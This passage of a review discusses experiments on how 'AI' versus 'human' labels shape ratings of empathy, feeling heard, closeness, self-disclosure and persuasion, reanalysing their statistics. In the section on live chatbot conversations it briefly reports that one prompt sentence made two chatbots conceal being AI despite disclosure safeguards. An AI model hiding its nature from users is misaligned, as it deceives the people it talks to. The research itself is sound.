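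Participants also rated how accurately the reply captured what they had said, how well the responder understood them, how close they felt to the responder, and how connected and trusting they felt. The table gives the label and content effects in points on the seven-point scales. The last column compares only truthfully labelled replies, where a negative number means the human replies scored higher.

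| Rating | Label effect (human label minus AI label) | Content effect (AI text minus human text) | AI text labelled AI compared with human text labelled human (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | 0.68 | 0.57 | −0.08 |
| Accuracy of the reply | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Responder understood me | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| Connection to the responder | 0.93 | 0.64 | −0.17 |

The label had its smallest effect on accuracy, which participants could check against their own account, and its largest on connection. Similarly, the label affected uninvolved readers' ratings of authenticity more than their ratings of quality. The connection measure averages trust and closeness, so it does not separate the label's effect on each.

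The human writers were ordinary online participants, not trained listeners. In a follow-up study, outside raters found that the AI offered more emotional support and fewer practical suggestions. Bing Chat was also more accurate than the human responders at guessing how strongly people felt each of six emotions.

The AI's replies were rather formulaic. Of the ten in the course page's printout, eight open with some version of "that sounds like a very" difficult or stressful situation. Each participant read only one reply, so they couldn't notice the repetition. Someone who used the chatbot every week probably would, so the content effect might shrink with use.

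### What honest disclosure would produce

If everyone disclosed authorship honestly, only two of the four conditions in the experiment by Yin and colleagues would remain: AI text labelled AI and human text labelled human. People felt about equally heard in these two (d = −0.08, p = 0.56), because they preferred the AI's replies but the AI label roughly cancelled that advantage.

Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe the ratings in these two conditions as equivalent, but the data don't establish that. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.34 to 0.20, so honestly labelled human replies could be rated about a third of a standard deviation higher. An equivalence test with a limit of d = 0.2 would fail, because the 90% interval reaches about −0.31.

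Despite the near tie, honestly labelled AI replies scored somewhat higher on accuracy (p = 0.051) and somewhat lower on connection (p = 0.18). Neither difference was significant, but both follow from the label affecting some ratings more than others. A chatbot that discloses that it is an AI might describe someone's problem better than a stranger would and still leave that person feeling less close to it than to the stranger.

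People felt most heard when they received an AI reply labelled as human. They felt more heard than people who received a correctly labelled human reply (d = 0.45). So someone who sends a friend an AI-written reply could gain by hiding that AI wrote it, at least if the friend suspects nothing.

### The same AI reply under two labels

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers labelled some as human and others as AI. People found the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them.

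In Study 1a, the researchers told 725 participants that they were paired with either an AI or another participant. Participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds while their partner supposedly wrote a response. They then read a reply about their experience written by GPT-4, which had been instructed to show understanding, shared feeling and care. The human label raised ratings of empathy (d = 0.34) and of "positivity resonance" (d = 0.43), a measure that combines mutual warmth and concern, a shared sense of being energised and uplifted, and mutual trust and respect.

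Other studies in the series found the same effect with different reply lengths, delays and AI models, including an open-source Llama model. Length and delay matter because participants might doubt that a person could type a long reply in one minute, or might take a short delay as a sign that the person had made little effort. An earlier version of the paper, *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, reported five of the studies, all preregistered, with 3,471 participants.

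Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among the 272 participants left after exclusions, the label effect was d = 0.47 for empathy and 0.37 for positivity resonance. Zhao notes that the empathy effect is larger than in the original study, but its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.7, so the two results are compatible.

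Zhao followed Rubin and colleagues in removing ratings more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. The group averages and sample sizes imply that this rule removed nine people from the AI group and four from the human group. Average ratings were above 8 out of 10, so only low ratings could have been that far from the mean. The rule therefore probably reduced the raw difference between the labels by removing more people who disliked the supposed AI reply.

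AI wrote every reply in these experiments, so they measure only the effect of the label. They can't show whether people would have preferred replies written by humans. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, human replies made people feel less heard than AI replies with the same label, so "people value human empathy more" doesn't imply that a human reply would have comforted the participants better.

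The studies also can't show whether a human label helps a reply or an AI label hurts it, because every reply carried one label or the other. The Harvard Business School AI Institute, where some of the researchers work, refers to a "human empathy premium". The Association for Psychological Science calls the same kind of difference an "AI penalty", a term it takes from Ong and colleagues.

### Understanding, shared feeling and care

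Rubin and colleagues also prompted the AI to write replies that each emphasised one kind of empathy: understanding, shared feeling or care. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, participants rated replies that expressed understanding almost the same whether they were labelled as human or AI. They rated replies that expressed shared feeling or care as more empathic when they believed a human had written them.

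This experiment varied the replies themselves. Festor and colleagues kept the advice the same and asked readers about different kinds of empathy, while Yin and colleagues asked about accuracy and connection. In all three studies, the label had a larger effect where the writer's own feelings or relationship with the reader mattered more, although Festor and colleagues did not find this for care. This agreement makes it less likely that the result comes from one set of prompts or one badly worded question.

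Zhao's replication is limited evidence that the label affects some kinds of empathy more than others. Participants rated all three kinds in the same reply, and the label effect was significant for shared feeling and care but not for understanding (p = 0.078). Effects on either side of the significance threshold may be the same size, and Zhao does not report testing whether these differ. Rubin and colleagues found no such difference in the original Study 1a, but they did in Study 1b.

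Labelling a chatbot's reply as AI may therefore lower people's ratings less when the reply summarises their situation than when it professes sympathy. People could still rate the sympathetic reply higher, so a designer would need to compare ratings of both kinds of reply under the AI label.

### When people suspect help from AI

The human label worked less well on people who doubted it. Some participants believed, without any prompting from the researchers, that AI had helped with the replies labeled as human, which were in fact written entirely by AI. These participants found the replies less empathic and supportive.

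Rubin and colleagues did not assign these suspicions, so the replies themselves may have caused them. A stiff or generic reply might disappoint someone and also make them suspect a chatbot. To test whether suspicion itself lowers ratings, researchers would have to raise it in randomly chosen participants, for example by telling them that their human partner had access to an AI writing tool. Reis and colleagues came close to this in their medical experiments with a joint physician-and-AI label, which lowered ratings of empathy.

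Zhao asked participants how much they suspected that the other kind of author had helped (an AI with human-labelled replies, a person with AI-labelled ones) and found no significant interaction between suspicion and the label (p = 0.28). This interaction tests whether suspicion affected ratings more under the human label than under the AI label, a difference that is hard to detect with so few participants. Rubin and colleagues' claim concerns only the human-labelled replies, for which Zhao's coefficients imply that ratings fell by about 0.31 points on a ten-point scale for each standard deviation of suspicion (p ≈ 0.03). The replication therefore agrees with the original finding better than Zhao's summary suggests.

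If suspicion lowers ratings, it could affect human writers who never used AI. Anat Perry, one of the project's leaders, warns in Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) that people may stop seeing messages as sincere as they begin to assume that every message is AI-generated. This is a prediction, since the experiments didn't follow anyone over time.

### Waiting for a person

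Rubin and colleagues also let people choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a human. Many chose to wait, and some were willing to wait days or weeks. Some chose to wait even for a human who would only read their account and not reply. Those who chose to wait expected a human to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and make them less lonely. Most of those who chose the AI were curious about it or wanted a quick answer. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a similar preference in its title.

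Reply quality can't explain that last choice, because there was no reply. The choice suggests that some people value having another person know what happened to them. If so, a recipient can value one of two identical messages more because a human read their account, without misjudging the wording of either.

The choices are otherwise weaker evidence about how labels affect responses. People made them before reading anything, so they reflect expectations, and someone who expects little from an AI may still feel better after its reply. A recent emotional experience recalled for an online study may also be less urgent than a crisis at night, so willingness to wait weeks in the study is little evidence of willingness to wait in a crisis.

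### Less fear of being judged

An AI label can also make support easier to accept. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six experiments with 3,341 employed Americans. The experiments were based on the idea that people expect AI to feel little and therefore to judge little. In the pilot study, people rated humans' capacity for negative judgement at 6.20 on a seven-point scale and AI's at 3.76.

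In the first two experiments, both run in 2021, participants imagined arriving late for work at a bookshop and heard a recording of a rude supervisor. They wrote about the incident and then heard a supportive message. The recording was the same whether they were told it came from a person or an AI. Those who thought it came from an AI were less afraid of being judged (d = 0.44 and 0.34) and less anxious (d = 0.57 and 0.30). In the second experiment, a stranger from a support hotline caused about as much fear of judgement as a coworker did, so the result doesn't depend on knowing the helper.

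In two later experiments, participants described a recent unpleasant encounter of their own and chatted with GPT-4o, which the researchers presented as either an AI or a trained hotline worker. Compared with those who saw the human label, participants who saw the AI label said the helper's empathy exceeded their expectations by more (d = 0.28 and 0.35). In the second experiment, which had 294 participants, they also rated the support as more effective (d = 0.33).

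The result on expectations is compatible with the findings of Rubin and colleagues, because an AI can do much better than someone expected and still seem less empathic than a person would. Before the first of these chats, participants had rated AI's capacity for empathy at 2.77 out of 7 and humans' at 6.18. Answers to the question also depend on the setting. With the same chatbot, average answers on a 0 to 100 scale were 13 to 15 points lower in the second experiment than in the first, while the label effects were only 6 and 9 points.

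The higher ratings for effectiveness, which come from one experiment that was not preregistered, are harder to reconcile with a general AI penalty. Participants were asked whether they could count on "this form of support" after future bad encounters, and a chatbot is easier to find again than a particular hotline worker. Some participants may also have doubted that GPT-4o's replies came from a human, which could have lowered ratings under the human label. Still, the experiment shows that the direction of a label effect can depend on whether researchers ask about empathy or practical help.

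Raveendhran and Foulk also compared AI with real human helpers, both truthfully labelled. In one sample, 448 people seeking support each sent one message and received one reply. Those who wrote to an AI were less afraid of being judged than those who wrote to a human (d = 0.43), but their negative mood, anxiety and stress afterwards did not differ significantly. In a longer conversation, 401 people rated AI and human support as about equally effective (p = 0.25). These results resemble the near tie between truthfully labelled conditions in the experiment by Yin and colleagues, but neither set of results demonstrates equivalence.

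Raveendhran and Foulk argue that lower fear of judgement and support that exceeds expectations separately improve the outcomes. But they measured both factors at the same time as the outcomes, after the support, so a calmer mood could equally have made people less worried about judgement. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that the label affects fear of judgement than that this fear affects the outcomes. They also covered only minor incidents, such as a rude stranger in a restaurant.

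### Do recipients react more strongly than outside readers?

The AI label lowered recipients' main ratings of feeling heard or empathy by d = 0.34 to 0.49. Among outside readers, the effect ranged from no clear effect in the first experiment by Festor and colleagues to about 0.27 for medical replies and as much as 0.59 for dating advice. So the penalty is more consistent among recipients, but it isn't always larger.

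Personal involvement may explain the difference, since people who have just described a painful experience may care more about who is listening than people rating a stranger's correspondence. However, none of these experiments randomly assigned people to receive a reply or observe an exchange, and the two groups of studies differ in other ways that could produce the same pattern.

Questions about feeling heard or connected concern the relationship with the responder, whereas advice studies often ask about the quality of a text. When Yin and colleagues asked recipients about accuracy, the label effect was only about d = 0.2, no larger than is usual among outside readers. This suggests that the question asked explains part of the difference in label effects, even among people with a personal stake.

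The labels may also have been more convincing. Participants in Study 1a by Rubin and colleagues believed they had a partner and waited a minute for that partner to write. A reader who sees "AI" above a text has less reason to think about the author. In the experiments by Festor and colleagues, the label effect became clear only after they repeated the label on every page, although they also changed other parts of the design.

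Finally, recipients usually read a single reply, with nothing to compare it to. Outside readers often rated several replies and could focus on differences in the writing. This would make the label matter more to recipients even if they had no special need for human attention.

An experimenter could separate involvement from these other causes by pairing each recipient with an outsider. Both would read the same description and the same reply, with the same label, and answer the same questions. If the label effect were larger among recipients, their involvement would be the reason. But the study would need nearly 1,000 people in each of its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between label effects of 0.45 and 0.27.

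## Profiles and conversations meant to create closeness

People often grow close by telling each other about themselves. According to social penetration theory, as *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* summarises it, relationships deepen as people move from sharing surface facts to sharing private feelings such as fear or distress. The review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a model in which people feel close to a listener whose response makes them feel understood, validated and cared for.

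In the 1990s, the psychologist Arthur Aron and colleagues built a procedure on this idea. Two strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions, which tends to make them feel closer. The questions are now widely known as the "36 questions to fall in love". Two recent experiments adapted them to test whether people feel less close to a partner they believe is an AI. Szczuka and colleagues concluded that the label made no difference, while Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* that the AI label reduced closeness. The averages in the two studies are more similar than these conclusions suggest.

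### The same answers under two labels

In June 2023, Szczuka and colleagues told people in Germany and Canada that they were testing a new matchmaking algorithm. Participants described themselves and the partner they wanted, and answered ten of Aron's questions. The researchers then told them that the algorithm had matched them with either a person or an AI, and showed them the match's answers to the same questions. ChatGPT 3.5 had written all of the match's answers, which were the same under both labels. Participants rated the appeal of each answer, then how close they felt to the match and how interested they were in friendship, love or sex with it. The researchers presented the match as an existing profile, and participants exchanged no messages with it.

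Kleinert and colleagues made the exchange look live. In spring 2024, students in Germany joined a 15-minute online task with a partner who was supposedly either another student of the same gender or an AI. They waited 50 seconds while the website appeared to search for someone. For each question, they gave their own answer before reading the partner's. Random pauses of three to ten seconds made it seem that the partner was sometimes still typing.

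The partner's answers had actually been written in advance. Some came from six real students, chosen at random from 20 who had answered the questions in a laboratory, believing that someone else in the room would read their answers. The others came from PaLM 2, a Google model that is now old. The researchers had used a one-sentence prompt to ask it to invent six typical students and answer as them. Participants rated closeness twice, after three introductory questions and after the eight main ones, on a version of the overlapping-circles scale with nine pairs instead of seven.

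In their second study, Kleinert and colleagues varied source and label independently and used only personal questions. The 334 participants felt less close to partners labelled AI than to those labelled human (p = 0.028). In the dating study, the label had no significant effect on closeness (p = 0.736) or intimate interest (p = 0.781). But that analysis controlled for how much participants liked the answers, which they rated after seeing the label. The table shows the averages without this adjustment.

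| Study and rating | Human label | AI label | Label effect | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szczuka and colleagues: closeness | 4.11 | 3.85 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Szczuka and colleagues: intimate interest | 3.17 | 3.00 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Szczuka and colleagues: liking of the answers | 5.39 | 5.09 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Kleinert and colleagues: closeness | 4.17 | 3.72 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

All four averages are lower under the AI label. In the dating study, the 95% confidence interval for the unadjusted effect on closeness runs from about d = −0.06 to 0.39, which includes both zero and the 0.25 that Kleinert and colleagues found. With 307 people, the dating study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.32, so it could easily have missed one of 0.25. Averaging the two studies gives a label effect on closeness of about d = 0.2, smaller than the effects on feeling heard and perceived empathy among people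 who received replies about their own troubles.

The exclusions in the dating study make even its unadjusted averages uncertain. Szczuka and colleagues dropped 192 people for misidentifying their match, and the reported numbers leave another 44 unaccounted for. The final sample had 171 people with the AI label and 136 with the human label. If random assignment made the groups about equal, the human group lost about half its members and the AI group lost a little over a third.

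Szczuka and colleagues suggest that participants struggled to imagine an AI persona. That would explain failures in the AI group, but the human group seems to have lost more people. Many of them may have recognised ChatGPT's style. If they also disliked the answers, removing them raised the average under the human label and inflated the label effect. Kleinert and colleagues excluded only 46 of 538 recruits, mostly for failing attention checks, so exclusions are less likely to have distorted their estimate.

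### Does the content matter more than the label?

Szczuka and colleagues argue that how a message is written and received may matter more than who delivers it. Their main evidence is that people who liked the answers more also felt closer to the match. Liking, age, loneliness and attitude to AI together explained about half of the variation in closeness, but only liking was a significant predictor.

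But the experiment never varied the quality of the answers. Everyone read text by the same model, so differences in how much people liked the answers came from the readers. A good mood or the hope of meeting a partner, for example, might have made someone both like the answers and feel close to the match.

Participants also liked the answers less when they believed an AI had given them, by 0.30 points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.02, calculated from the averages). Each additional point of liking went with about one additional point of closeness, so the difference in liking would predict a difference in closeness of about 0.30 points. The actual difference was 0.26, so adjusting for liking removed essentially the whole effect of the label on closeness. The same calculation accounts for the difference in intimate interest.

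Participants who saw the AI label also rated the match as less natural, human-like, conscious and lifelike, by roughly 0.3 to 0.55 standard deviations. Among those matched with an AI, people who found it more natural, conscious and lifelike liked its answers more. Szczuka and colleagues take this as a sign that perceived human qualities matter more than the label, and connect it with media evocation, a theory about how people reflect on what machines are. The results fit at least as well with another explanation, that the label made the match seem less human, which made its answers less appealing and the match feel less close. The experiment can't confirm this order, since participants may also have judged the match more lifelike because they liked its answers.

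*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) provides better evidence that content affects closeness, because it experimentally varied how an AI behaved. People felt 0.76 points closer to the warmest version of the AI than to the least warm, and 0.41 points closer to the most competent version than to the least competent. Two kinds of empathy, understanding feelings and sharing them, each added about a quarter of a point. All these effects are on closeness to an AI, so we can't tell whether they are larger or smaller than the effect of calling the same partner human.

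### AI and human answers to personal questions

In their first study, Kleinert and colleagues compared human-written and AI-written answers, but all 322 participants believed that their partner was human. Half answered small-talk questions, for example about their favourite season or a new flavour of ice cream. The other half answered personal questions, such as what they valued most in a friendship and when they had last cried. The researchers had predicted that human-written answers would create more closeness, especially on personal topics.

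On personal topics, participants who read AI-written answers finished with an average closeness of 4.48, compared with 3.85 for those who read human-written ones (d ≈ 0.36, p = 0.028). In small talk, the human answers scored higher, at 4.33 against 3.82, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.091). The effect of the source differed significantly between personal topics and small talk (p = 0.005).

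These ratings are from the end of the task. The table also gives ratings from before the main questions, calculated by subtracting the reported rises from the final averages. The final averages for the two AI-labelled groups are approximate because they were calculated from the overall means.

| Questions, text and label | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk, human text labelled human | 3.20 | 4.33 | 1.13 |
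| Small talk, AI text labelled human | 2.83 | 3.82 | 0.99 |
| Personal, human text labelled human | 2.78 | 3.85 | 1.07 |
| Personal, AI text labelled human | 3.15 | 4.48 | 1.33 |
| Personal, human text labelled AI | 2.7 | 3.7 | 1.03 |
| Personal, AI text labelled AI | 2.7 | 3.7 | 1.02 |

Up to the first rating, the four groups with the human label had the same experience. They believed their partner was a person, and they read introductory answers that the AI had written for every partner so that names, ages and fields of study would match. Yet the people who were about to read the AI's personal answers already felt 0.37 points closer to their partner than those about to read the human ones. Only chance can explain that difference, which makes up more than half of the final gap of 0.63 points.

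Between the first rating and the last, closeness rose by 0.26 points more with the AI's personal answers than with the human ones. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.1 to 0.6, so the human answers may have worked just as well. In small talk, the human text had a chance lead of the same size at the first rating, so comparing the rises also weakens the evidence that the AI's advantage depends on the topic.

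Kleinert and colleagues had planned to analyse only the final ratings. They reasoned that the introductions would already have influenced the first ratings, as would people's attitudes to AI in the groups with the AI label. This is a good reason not to subtract the first rating when comparing labels, because subtracting it would remove part of the label's effect. But this doesn't apply to the first study, where the label and the source of the introductions were the same for everyone. Adjusting for the first rating there would have made the comparison of texts fairer and probably more precise.

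The researchers compared the rises in closeness in one analysis, which combined small talk and personal questions. Closeness rose by 1.16 points with AI text and 1.10 with human text, and an equivalence test ruled out a difference larger than 0.35 standard deviations. So the first study supports the claim that AI text labelled human built closeness about as well as human text. The study's evidence that AI text did better on personal questions is much weaker.

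#### How much closeness an AI label prevents

Participants who believed their partner was an AI felt about one point closer to it by the end of the conversation, compared with a rise of 1.21 points under the human label. Part of both rises may come from answering the same question twice in a task that was obviously about getting to know someone. A control group that rated its partner twice without a conversation in between would show how much.

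The difference between the two rises, 0.18 points, could easily be due to chance. Most of the final 0.45-point gap between the labels was already present at the first rating, when participants averaged about 2.96 with the human label and 2.69 with the AI label. The AI label may therefore have lowered initial closeness more than it slowed later growth, though this is also uncertain because groups with identical experiences differed by even more at that stage. The distinction matters for the researchers' conclusion that the label weakened relationship building, because slower growth would add up over months of conversation, while a fixed gap of a quarter of a point would matter little.

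#### "Only when labelled as human"

The paper's full title ends with the claim that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". In the second study, AI text scored 0.63 points above human text under the human label, while both scored about 3.7 under the AI label. However, the difference in the AI's advantage between the two labels was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). Based on the averages, the advantage was about 0.6 points larger under the human label, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to 1.4. The data are therefore compatible with an equal AI advantage under both labels, and also with a large difference.

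The second study isn't a new test of the AI's advantage either. Its two human-labelled groups are the groups that answered personal questions in the first study, so the AI text's chance head start affects both studies. An experiment would need about 310 people in each of the four groups for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 points between the two advantages. Kleinert and colleagues had about 84 per group.

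Other crossed experiments give little reason to expect such a difference. Yin and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both found that the label effect was similar for AI-written and human-written text. Closeness could work differently, but the simpler reading is that the label has about the same effect whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

For honest use, the relevant comparison is between AI text labelled AI and human text labelled human. Their final averages were about 3.7 and 3.85, similar to the near tie that Yin and colleagues found. Here too, the groups were too small to show that the two are equivalent.

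### What the partner reveals

Kleinert and colleagues attribute the AI's higher closeness scores on personal questions to greater self-disclosure. They scored self-disclosure with a program that measures the share of words about the self, emotions and social life. The six AI partners averaged 38 and the six human partners 32, with answers of similar length. Participants tended to feel closer to partners with higher self-disclosure scores (r = 0.24).

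The correlation between disclosure and closeness arises partly because the AI partners had both higher disclosure scores and higher closeness ratings than the human partners. That difference alone would produce a correlation of about 0.14. The remaining correlation suggests that disclosure may also matter among partners of the same kind, but there were only six of each, so one unusually likeable character could have produced it.

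The researchers also propose that people respond to a partner's openness by disclosing more themselves. Participants used slightly more self-disclosing words with AI partners (34.8 against 33.3, p = 0.049). However, their own disclosure was not significantly related to how close they felt (p = 0.139), although the paper's discussion describes the two as associated. The evidence is therefore stronger for the role of the partner's disclosure than for reciprocal disclosure.

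The word count may not measure disclosure well. In the answers Kleinert and colleagues published, all six AI partners begin their reply about childhood by restating the question, with the words "If I could change anything about how I grew up". They do much the same when asked how they would live if they had a year left. Each restatement adds several uses of "I", which raises the score without revealing anything.

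The human answers are sometimes more revealing. Asked about their upbringing, the AI character Sarah wishes she had spent more time in nature, while the woman who answered under the same name wishes her parents had gone to therapy before having children. The man who answered as Thomas recalls visiting his dying grandfather, and the AI's Thomas recalls climbing Kilimanjaro. The AI says more about crying. Its Anna says she cried when she told her mother about a breakup, while the student who answered as Anna says only that she generally doesn't cry in front of others and last did so six or seven months earlier. Having independent readers rate how much each answer reveals would test the explanation better than counting words.

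These invented lives also make the label effect harder to interpret. Participants with the AI label were reading about a mother, a breakup and a childhood that an AI couldn't have had, so the label implied that the stories were false. Some of the drop in closeness may have been a reaction to the pretence. A chatbot that talked about itself without claiming a human past would avoid this problem, though it would have less to disclose. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes earlier research on self-disclosing machines as mixed. In one study, a self-disclosing chatbot encouraged users to share deeper thoughts over time, while in another, a chatbot's deep disclosures failed to create intimacy.

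Neither closeness experiment tested how people react when a partner responds to what they disclose. The dating profiles and the students' answers were written before the participants wrote anything, and Kleinert and colleagues designed the laboratory sessions so that the human writers would not refer to a partner's earlier answers. A participant who described a difficult childhood received the partner's own story but no comment on theirs. The review of chatbot relationships treats feeling understood as central to intimacy, so a real conversation could give the AI or the human an advantage that these tasks could not detect. Kleinert and colleagues add that their human writers had no particular goal, and that people trying to befriend someone might do better.

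### What people tell a supposed machine

If mutual disclosure creates closeness, the label could also affect closeness by changing what people are willing to say. Some experiments from before LLMs found that people were more willing to open up to a machine than to a person.

*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) reported an experiment with a virtual interviewer, an animated woman on a screen who asked about symptoms such as poor sleep. The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled her, and others that a person in another room could see and hear them and was choosing her questions. They separately varied whether a person or a program actually controlled her, so each statement was true for some of the participants who heard it and false for others.

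Participants who believed the interviewer was automated were less afraid of being judged (p = 0.03) and tried less to make a good impression (p = 0.05). Whether the interviewer was actually automated made no significant difference to either. The paper reports the effect on fear as d = 0.75, but its means and test statistics imply about 0.39. The lower figure is close to the reduction in fear of judgement that Raveendhran and Foulk later found when people believed support came from an AI.

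The researchers again excluded many recruits, keeping about 145 of 239 after they removed people who misidentified who was in control, sessions in which the human operator had learned what the participant believed, and sessions in which the system failed. The conference paper measured only how people felt about disclosing. Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* describes the later journal version, led by Gale Lucas, which reported that people also disclosed more openly and honestly when they believed only a computer was involved.

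The human label in this experiment meant that an unseen stranger was watching. One participant complained about the people "listening in" and would have said more without them. The comparison may therefore show the effect of being observed more than that of talking to a human. An AI label may do less to encourage disclosure today, because someone who writes to a chatbot may know that the company stores the conversation and that its staff could read it.

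In 2018, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner published an experiment on the benefits of disclosing feelings. Participants chatted online about either their feelings or their schedule for the day, with a partner they believed to be a chatbot or a person. The partner was always a person, because chatbots could not yet reply well to emotional disclosures. In Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, Ho reports that people who talked about their feelings felt better, more understood and warmer towards their partner than those who discussed their schedule. People disclosed as much and benefited equally whether they believed their partner was a chatbot or a person.

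According to *Replika in the Metaverse*, the study had 98 participants, or about 25 in each of the four groups. Even if the two labels had produced identical averages, the 90% confidence interval would have run from about d = −0.33 to 0.33, which includes the effect that Kleinert and colleagues found on closeness. The study was even less able to test whether emotional disclosure helps equally under both labels, because that requires comparing two differences. It shows that people can benefit from confiding in a partner they believe is a chatbot, but it can't establish that they benefit as much as with a partner they believe is human.

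Ho found more differences in other work. In a dissertation, Ho (2018) reports that disclosure behaviour and future well-being depended on whether the partner was a person or a conversational AI. Ho writes in Public Health Post that chatbot partners can be more distracting than human ones in some conversations, and that the results depend on the topic and on how the partner responds.

### Live conversations with chatbots

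Researchers can now use a real chatbot instead of a hidden person playing one, but it has to pass as a person when they label it human. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a single sentence in the prompt was enough to make Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o conceal that they were AI, despite safeguards that should have made them disclose it. Participants got to know one human and one LLM partner without being told that either was an AI. Because both partners had the human label, researchers can use this design to compare trust in the two sources but not the effects of the labels.

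*Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots* varied the label in live chats. Participants each had two short, open-ended conversations with chatbots. They knew that one partner was a chatbot and falsely believed that the other was human. They disclosed more when they believed they were talking to a person, the opposite of the result with the virtual interviewer. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* quotes the researchers as saying that the effects were not dramatic in size. The experiment had only 22 participants, so it gives a poor estimate of how large the effects are.

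*Digital Confessions* reports an experiment with 286 people that compared a human partner with a chatbot, each showing either low or high empathy. Participants rated their own disclosures as equally intimate with both partners. With about 143 people per partner type, the study would probably have detected a difference of a third of a standard deviation, but could have missed a smaller one. These self-ratings also may not reflect how intimate the participants' messages were.

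Kleinert and colleagues found that participants wrote an average of 198 words when they believed their partner was human and 182 when they believed it was an AI (p = 0.022). The share of self-disclosing words was almost identical, so by this measure the shorter texts written to the supposed AI were no less personal.

The researchers suggest that people felt less close to the supposed AI because they were less motivated to engage with it. Participants who wrote more felt closer (r = 0.26), but the relationship is too weak to explain most of the label effect. A difference of 16 or 17 words corresponds to about 0.12 points of closeness, roughly a quarter of the 0.45-point gap. Feeling closer could also have led participants to write more.

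The results on disclosure may conflict because the studies differed in how much people risked by disclosing. In a health interview, a human listener could think badly of someone who admits to a stigmatised problem, so an AI label removes a reason to hold back. In a casual chat, people have less to be ashamed of and may make more effort for someone who could take an interest in them. Researchers could test this explanation by asking people about embarrassing and harmless subjects under each label. If it is right, the AI label should increase disclosure on the embarrassing subjects and reduce it on the harmless ones.

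In a live conversation, the AI label could also lower closeness partly by making the conversation itself worse. In the study by Kleinert and colleagues, the partner's answers stayed the same however little a participant wrote. A real chatbot that receives a shorter message has less to respond to and may give a more generic reply, which could make the person feel less understood and write even less. Researchers could measure this by showing the transcripts, without labels, to new readers and asking how attentive the partner seemed. If the partner seemed less attentive in conversations under the AI label, the participants' own behaviour would explain part of the effect.

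## Whether the label changes beliefs and behaviour

People who rate an AI-labelled message lower may still come to agree with it. In experiments on policy arguments, AI-labelled text persuaded readers about as well as the same text without a label. Results for conspiracy beliefs conflict. In some tasks, the label seems to change people's behaviour.

### Policy arguments

For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues asked 1,601 Americans in July 2024 how much they agreed with a policy claim, showed them a message arguing for it, and asked again. GPT-4o wrote the four messages, each about 100 words long with two pieces of evidence and an expert quotation. They argued that geoengineering is too risky to consider, that importing drugs threatens safety controls and the domestic industry, that college athletes should receive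 salaries, and that social media platforms should be liable for harmful posts. The researchers chose issues on which few people have firm views, so that a message had a good chance of changing minds.

Each participant read one message, attributed to "an expert AI model", to a human policy expert, or to nobody. Both labels mentioned training in US policy, so this experiment largely avoids the problem in the medical studies, where only the human author had a doctor's licence.

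| Measure (0–100 scale) | AI label | Human label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in support | 9.44 | 10.73 | 9.35 |
| Rise in confidence | 7.96 | 8.29 | 6.79 |
| Perceived accuracy | 63.49 | 64.75 | 63.86 |
| Willingness to share | 43.93 | 45.66 | 45.61 |

None of the differences between labels was significant. After adjustment for the policy and initial support, AI-labelled messages persuaded people 0.11 points more than unlabelled ones (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). The standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 16 points, so the data rule out an effect larger than roughly d = 0.12. The comparison with unlabelled messages matters most for disclosure laws, because human-written text would carry no label under most proposals.

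The comparison with the human label is less conclusive. AI-labelled messages persuaded people 1.04 points less than human-labelled ones, with an interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. Gallegos and colleagues call persuasion "nearly equivalent" across labels, and a loss of 2.9 points would be only about d = 0.18. But it would be more than a quarter of the 10.7 points that the human-labelled messages gained. A limit such as d = 0.2 for treating the labels as equivalent is generous when the whole effect of a message is only about d = 0.6.

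The researchers counted 94.6% of people with the AI label and 89.3% of those with the human label as believing it, including people who hadn't wondered about the author until they were asked. When the researchers left out those who doubted their label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points (p = 0.063). Disbelief may have hidden a small effect, or the exclusions may have biased the comparison. Older participants reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one, by about 3 points, but age was one of five characteristics the researchers tested, so this difference could be due to chance.

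Perceived accuracy did not differ by label either, so this experiment isn't an example of a label changing ratings without changing beliefs. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) provide a better example in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*. They showed 3,861 British adults, recruited from a random sample of addresses, an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. For half the participants, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated it.

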